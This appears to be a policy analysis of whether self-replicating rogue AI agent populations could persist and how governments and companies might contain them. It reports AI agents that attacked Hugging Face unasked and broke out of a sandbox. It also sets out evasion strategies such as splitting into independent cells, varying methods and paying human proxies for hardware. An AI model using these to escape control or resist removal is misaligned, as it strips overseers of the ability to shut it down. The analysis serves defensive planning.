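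AI agents would also cost more to run than a botnet. In Sabin (2026), *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, explained that a traditional botnet runs on hijacked devices at little cost to its operator, whereas a swarm of AI agents needs a model and the computing power to run it. A company that provides a commercial model can monitor the agents and cut them off. Open-weight models remove that control, but the agents still need computing power, and Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

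Hijacking servers would currently make a rogue AI population only a little harder to contain. Few servers on the public internet have suitable GPUs, and Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to uncontrolled copying is probably finding ones that an agent can reach and break into.

Defenders might therefore do better to control access to computing power than to try to prevent every theft. Stopping agents from earning or stealing money is hard, but stopping them from spending it on GPUs may be easier. Governments could track shipments of advanced chips, keep inventories of them and require features that reveal a chip's location. They could also require cloud companies to check their customers, much as firms that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences.

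Governments would probably respond more forcefully than they do to fraud, because the spread of AI that nobody controls would be new and frightening. AI companies would also have strong reasons to help, since the public might blame them for the rogue agents. These companies have far more GPUs than the agents could easily get, so they could run more AI to find the agents than the agents could run to hide.

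Safe havens might also disappear. Russia may benefit from tolerating ransomware crews, but uncontrolled agents would be a bad risk for any government, because nobody could guarantee that they would not attack the country that sheltered them.

### The case that some agents would survive

Hacker networks and insurgent groups have often survived determined efforts to eliminate them. LockBit restarted within days of losing its servers, and members of Conti were still extorting companies four years after the group dissolved. Roughly human skill at computer security and at hiding their tracks could be enough for rogue AI agents to last as long.

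A population could also split into cells, each with its own servers, accounts and money. Suppose there are 100 cells, and defenders have a 90% chance of finding any one of them within a year. On average, ten cells survive. If finding one cell doesn't affect the chance of finding another, defenders have about a 0.003% chance of finding all 100. Even with a 99% chance of finding each cell, they would find all of them only about 37% of the time. Any surviving cells can then grow again.

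This calculation may be too favourable to the agents, because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. A habit shared by all the cells could expose many of them at once, just as similar tricks helped researchers connect the RubyGems attack with the wiki agents. Agents could reduce this risk by running different models or deliberately varying their methods, but that would be hard to do consistently across 100 cells.

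Arrests would not help either. The threat of prison does not apply to software. When police arrest a skilled ransomware developer, the group also loses his knowledge and contacts, but if defenders delete one copy of an agent, the other copies can still do everything it could.

Agents might still be deterred in other ways. Vermeer (2025) does not examine deterrence, coercion or persuasion in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, but considers them likely to be critical parts of an overall strategy. An agent pursuing a long-term goal might avoid actions that would make it lose its servers. However, a bargain with one cell would not bind the others, and defenders might not know how many cells there were.

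The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it once people have downloaded it, and anyone can retrain the model to remove its safety training. Experiments in 2026 showed that AI agents can break into poorly protected servers and set up working copies of a model, which can then do the same elsewhere. Air and colleagues warn that there would be "no single off switch" if such copying began outside a laboratory.

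Controls on GPUs would leave gaps too. Many gaming and data-centre chips are already in circulation, with no public record of who has them. Some companies also rent out powerful servers with few identity checks. Agents could pay people to buy or rent hardware for them, just as North Korean programmers use American accomplices. If the United States and its allies tightened their rules, another country might keep looser ones to attract AI businesses.

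Even if rogue agents survived, governments and companies could probably shut them out of most of the world's GPUs, and the agents' position would worsen as newer chips came under tighter control. The agents would be unlikely to get even 5% of all GPUs. Surviving would not by itself let them take over or cause great damage. Defenders might therefore be able to keep the population small but not eliminate it. However, even a small fraction of the world's GPUs could run a great many agents.

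### Which causes of inaction would apply to AI agents?

The table shows which of the reasons why known cybercrime continues might also apply to a rogue AI population.

| Cause of inaction against cybercrime | Would it apply to AI agents? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Operators live in a safe haven | Unknown | There would be no operator to protect, but a country could still refuse to shut down servers |
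| Evidence is scattered and legal requests are slow | Yes | Agents could rent servers in several countries and move before a reply arrived |
| No single body has authority over all the parts | Yes | The agents, their hosts and their victims could all be in different countries |
| There are too few investigators | Probably not after a spectacular attack, but possibly before one | Governments can move staff quickly once they see an emergency |
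| Losses are spread over many victims | Yes, if the agents live off small frauds | No single loss would justify a large investigation |
| Action may harm bystanders | Yes | Agents could run on hijacked machines or on servers that lawful customers also use |
| Diplomatic aims come first | Unknown | A common threat could bring rivals together or make them more suspicious |
| Watching seems worth more than striking | Less often | The population could grow while defenders watched |

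Predicting a forceful response assumes that the agents do something alarming. If they earned money through small frauds or ordinary programming work, their activity might look like any other minor cybercrime and get the same low priority. OpenAI's on-call staff similarly underestimated the company's own agents in June 2026. A population that grew without attracting attention could be large by the time anyone became alarmed.

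The argument that no country would shelter the agents also has weaknesses. A hosting company could make money from them, and its government might not investigate as long as the victims were abroad. Some officials might hope to study the agents or use them against a rival. Others might doubt a foreign government's claim that the servers were running rogue AI, especially if that government had recently sanctioned them. Russia's arrests over the Cryptex exchange suggest that a host country may act once inaction starts to hurt its own interests, but by then the agents could have spread widely.

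Authority over a rogue AI population would be harder to establish than it was inside OpenAI. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings in which AI agents interact. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can intervene on its own. In the second, several organisations agree on common rules, but none can control the whole system. The third is the open internet, where there is no central authority and effective controls depend increasingly on public infrastructure and collective action.

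Even in that last setting, the Australian study assumes that an organisation governs at least one of the interacting agents, which would not be true of a rogue population. Cloud companies, payment firms and network operators could each act against the part they saw, as they can against criminal hosting, but none would be responsible for the whole population.

### Would the brakes on cybercrime still work?

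Cybercrime has not come close to threatening a whole society, but that is an uncertain guide to what AI agents could do. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, attributes the limited strategic effect of past cyber operations to three characteristics and expects AI to change all of them, though to different degrees. Four other factors may limit the damage from ransomware and fraud, and each depends on something about human criminals or their victims.

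**Fear of a strong response** briefly restrained ransomware groups after the Colonial Pipeline attack, but it is unclear whether it would restrain AI agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a discouraging precedent, since some joined in despite writing that the attack was wrong. But they had little to lose, because their runs were going to end soon. Agents trying to survive for months would have more to lose.

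**Limits set by host governments** would probably be weaker. A government could threaten to shut down the agents' servers, which might have some effect if they depended on that country. If they had copies in ten countries, losing those in one country would matter much less to them than prison does to a person. The agents might also not know which government had power over the servers they were using.

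**Refusal by victims and businesses** would still help. A company that learned it was dealing with rogue AI might refuse to pay a ransom, and a cloud provider would have good reason to close the AI's account. But they can refuse on these grounds only if they know they are dealing with rogue AI, and companies that employed North Korean programmers usually did not know who they had hired. Agents that hijacked computing power would not need anyone's consent, although the shortage of suitable servers would limit how much they could take.

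**Failure to reinvest** would be the least dependable limit on growth, because agents could spend nearly all their income on running more copies, each with the skills of the original.

This might take little profit. Air and colleagues tested some models that can run on a single data-centre GPU, which they say costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. At $1.50 an hour, that is about $1,100 a month. If each agent ran on one such GPU, earned about $1,400 a month and spent it all on computing power, the population would double every three months. Each agent's profit after paying for its GPU would be only about $300 a month.

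Nobody knows whether agents running on such small models could reliably earn that much. As their numbers grew, they would compete for work and victims, and customers or police would cut off some of their income. But the example doesn't depend on unusual wealth or skill. Identity checks or higher prices could slow growth by making computing power more expensive. If its cost rose by 27%, these agents could no longer afford to multiply.

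### Amodei's warning of a persistent botnet

The most prominent warning about uncontrolled agents came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, on 12 September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He estimated the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected it to grow if AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

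Amodei's argument starts from the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents did little economic damage but cooperated against targets nobody had asked them to attack. He notes that other companies, including Anthropic, have had similar but less severe incidents. He believes that more capable agents with similar tendencies could have caused a catastrophe, and that AI has been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it increasingly helps build its successors.

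The botnet forecast was part of a proposal to slow down AI development. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) quotes Altman as agreeing that companies needed to "pace the frontier". Altman could support slowing down without accepting the forecast.

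Many security experts objected to the forecast. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive because it has so many different networks and technologies. She also asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that such scenarios leave out the steps between concept and reality. He is right about the essay's short passage on the botnet, which does not explain how the agents would get enough computing power or keep control of so many machines.

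Others questioned what the Hugging Face attack proves, since OpenAI had turned off some of its safeguards for the test. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do and that the sandbox was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who also advises OpenAI on risk, called the incident an example of negligence. They may be right about the cause, but Amodei's worry applies even if the agents broke free because of carelessness rather than exceptional ability. If careless companies can release dangerous agents by accident, the same carelessness would do more harm with more capable agents.

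John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, raised the most specific technical objection. He said fears of a takeover would be more realistic if there were evidence that models could copy themselves to other systems. Air and colleagues had published such evidence four months earlier. But Thickstun said that running the most capable current models also takes "massive data centers", and that little of the world's computing infrastructure can host them.

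This hardware limit is real, although he probably overstates it. AI companies need huge data centres to train models and serve millions of customers, but a single copy needs much less hardware. A model with ten trillion weights, each stored in half a byte, would need 5 terabytes of memory. A server with eight H100s, a common data-centre GPU, has about 640 gigabytes, so eight such servers could barely hold the weights, and a working system would need a few more. At the prices Air and colleagues give for H100s, renting eight servers would cost at least $115,000 a month. One copy of the model could serve many agents at once, but the bill would still be a serious obstacle for a new population, and such a large rental by an unknown customer would be conspicuous. Smaller models would be cheaper to run but also less capable.

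Some of the experts Sabin interviewed thought Amodei could be right about the damage. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. In 2024, a faulty update from one cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, even though the company was trying to fix it. Agents that had compromised a similar provider might instead try to prolong the damage.

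Most of the objections concern the claim that agents could take over the entire internet. They are less effective against the claim that the agents could be "persistent". A botnet could control a tiny part of the internet and still resist removal for years, as Conficker did. But Conficker persisted partly because it needed almost nothing from the machines it infected, while AI agents would need expensive hardware whose owners might notice the activity. Amodei's window of 6 to 12 months runs from March to September 2027, so the question is still open.

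### What could governments do about a population that had spread?

RAND, an American research organisation, has tested how officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times, starting in spring 2025. The 50 participants played senior members of the US National Security Council, which advises the president on security. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations.

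In the first half of the exercise, an unknown attacker took control of vehicles, robots and parts of the power and water systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks occurred around the world. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents had spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. Nobody knew their motives.

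Participants' preferred response depended heavily on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If it was rogue agents, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to secure networks and stop the agents from spreading. The United States could hardly do both at once, so wrongly blaming China early on could damage relations with a country whose help it would soon need.

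Attribution therefore matters more here than in a typical takedown, because governments would have to decide whether to treat each other as enemies or partners. The participants still found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres the attacker might have compromised.

Participants in the exercise also thought the government could do little. They wanted ways to shut down selected machines without shutting down everything, but doubted that the government knew which machines were vulnerable or could coordinate with their makers. They asked for rapid analysis of unfamiliar AI models, communications the agents could not compromise, and a private channel to China that officials would set up before a crisis. In all four runs they wanted to strike back at the agents but were unsure how.

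Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the agents. They were pessimistic partly because, in the scenario, the agents had spread worldwide before anyone identified them. In the second half, the participants knew what they were facing and still lacked the tools to stop it, which shows that even full knowledge of the agents might come too late. The exercise does not show that agents could spread that far before being identified, or that an earlier response would fail.

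Vermeer examines what tools the United States might have against a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. He considers three measures that could in principle work globally and that the country might be able to use quickly and on its own.

**Electromagnetic pulses.** The United States could explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to produce pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even if the power grid failed, data centre walls might protect the computers inside. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

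**Shutting down the internet** might stop the agents from spreading and coordinating. One method would interfere with how networks direct traffic, but it would require control of nearly all the largest network operators, many of them outside the United States. Another would disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. This is more practical because nine of the twelve organisations that run the system's main servers have their headquarters in the United States, but agents could store the numerical addresses and do without the names. Disconnecting cables and exchange points would slow traffic without stopping it, because the internet has so many alternative routes.

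A shutdown would also cut off hospitals, banks and the people trying to remove the agents. If it worked, it would keep the agents where they were, but responders would still have to find and delete them.

Defenders could use other AI programs against a rogue AI. One kind would spread across computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. Another would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. These programs would be more selective than a nuclear explosion or an internet shutdown, but nobody has shown that they would work against a sophisticated opponent. They might also escape control, leaving defenders with a second population to remove.

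Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably, so prevention is of the highest importance. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as isolating a network or cutting power to a data centre, which he thinks would probably be better if responders could identify specific targets and did not need a global effect. Visibility would help most here, because responders who knew where the agents were running would have less reason to consider shutting down the whole internet. They would still need whoever controlled the power supply and the building to cooperate.

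### Growth, harm and removal

A visible rogue population would probably stop growing eventually, because GPUs are scarce and expensive, and hiding and earning money would get harder as the population grew. Growth could stop early if companies checked who was renting powerful servers and acted quickly on suspicious accounts. If they were slow, the population might keep growing until it ran out of affordable computing power. No one can yet estimate how large it would be when growth stopped.

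There is much less reason to expect **harm to stay limited**, even if the population stopped growing. Victims and businesses could refuse to deal with agents they recognised. But agents would probably reinvest more than human criminals do, and nobody knows whether they would avoid provoking governments. Limited computing power should make agents unlikely to take over the whole internet in the near future, but it offers less protection against an attack on a software provider that thousands of hospitals and companies use. Governments would also need to state how much harm they would accept, and none has done so for rogue AI.

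Whether defenders could **remove the population at will** depends mostly on the model and where it runs. If all the agents used one company's commercial model through its servers, the company could probably stop them within days of deciding to act. The same might be true of an open-weight model running in a few data centres in cooperative countries. If copies of an open-weight model were running in many separate cells, on hardware in several countries, defenders probably could not remove them at will with current methods. They might delete most of the copies they could see, but they could not reliably confirm that they had found the rest.
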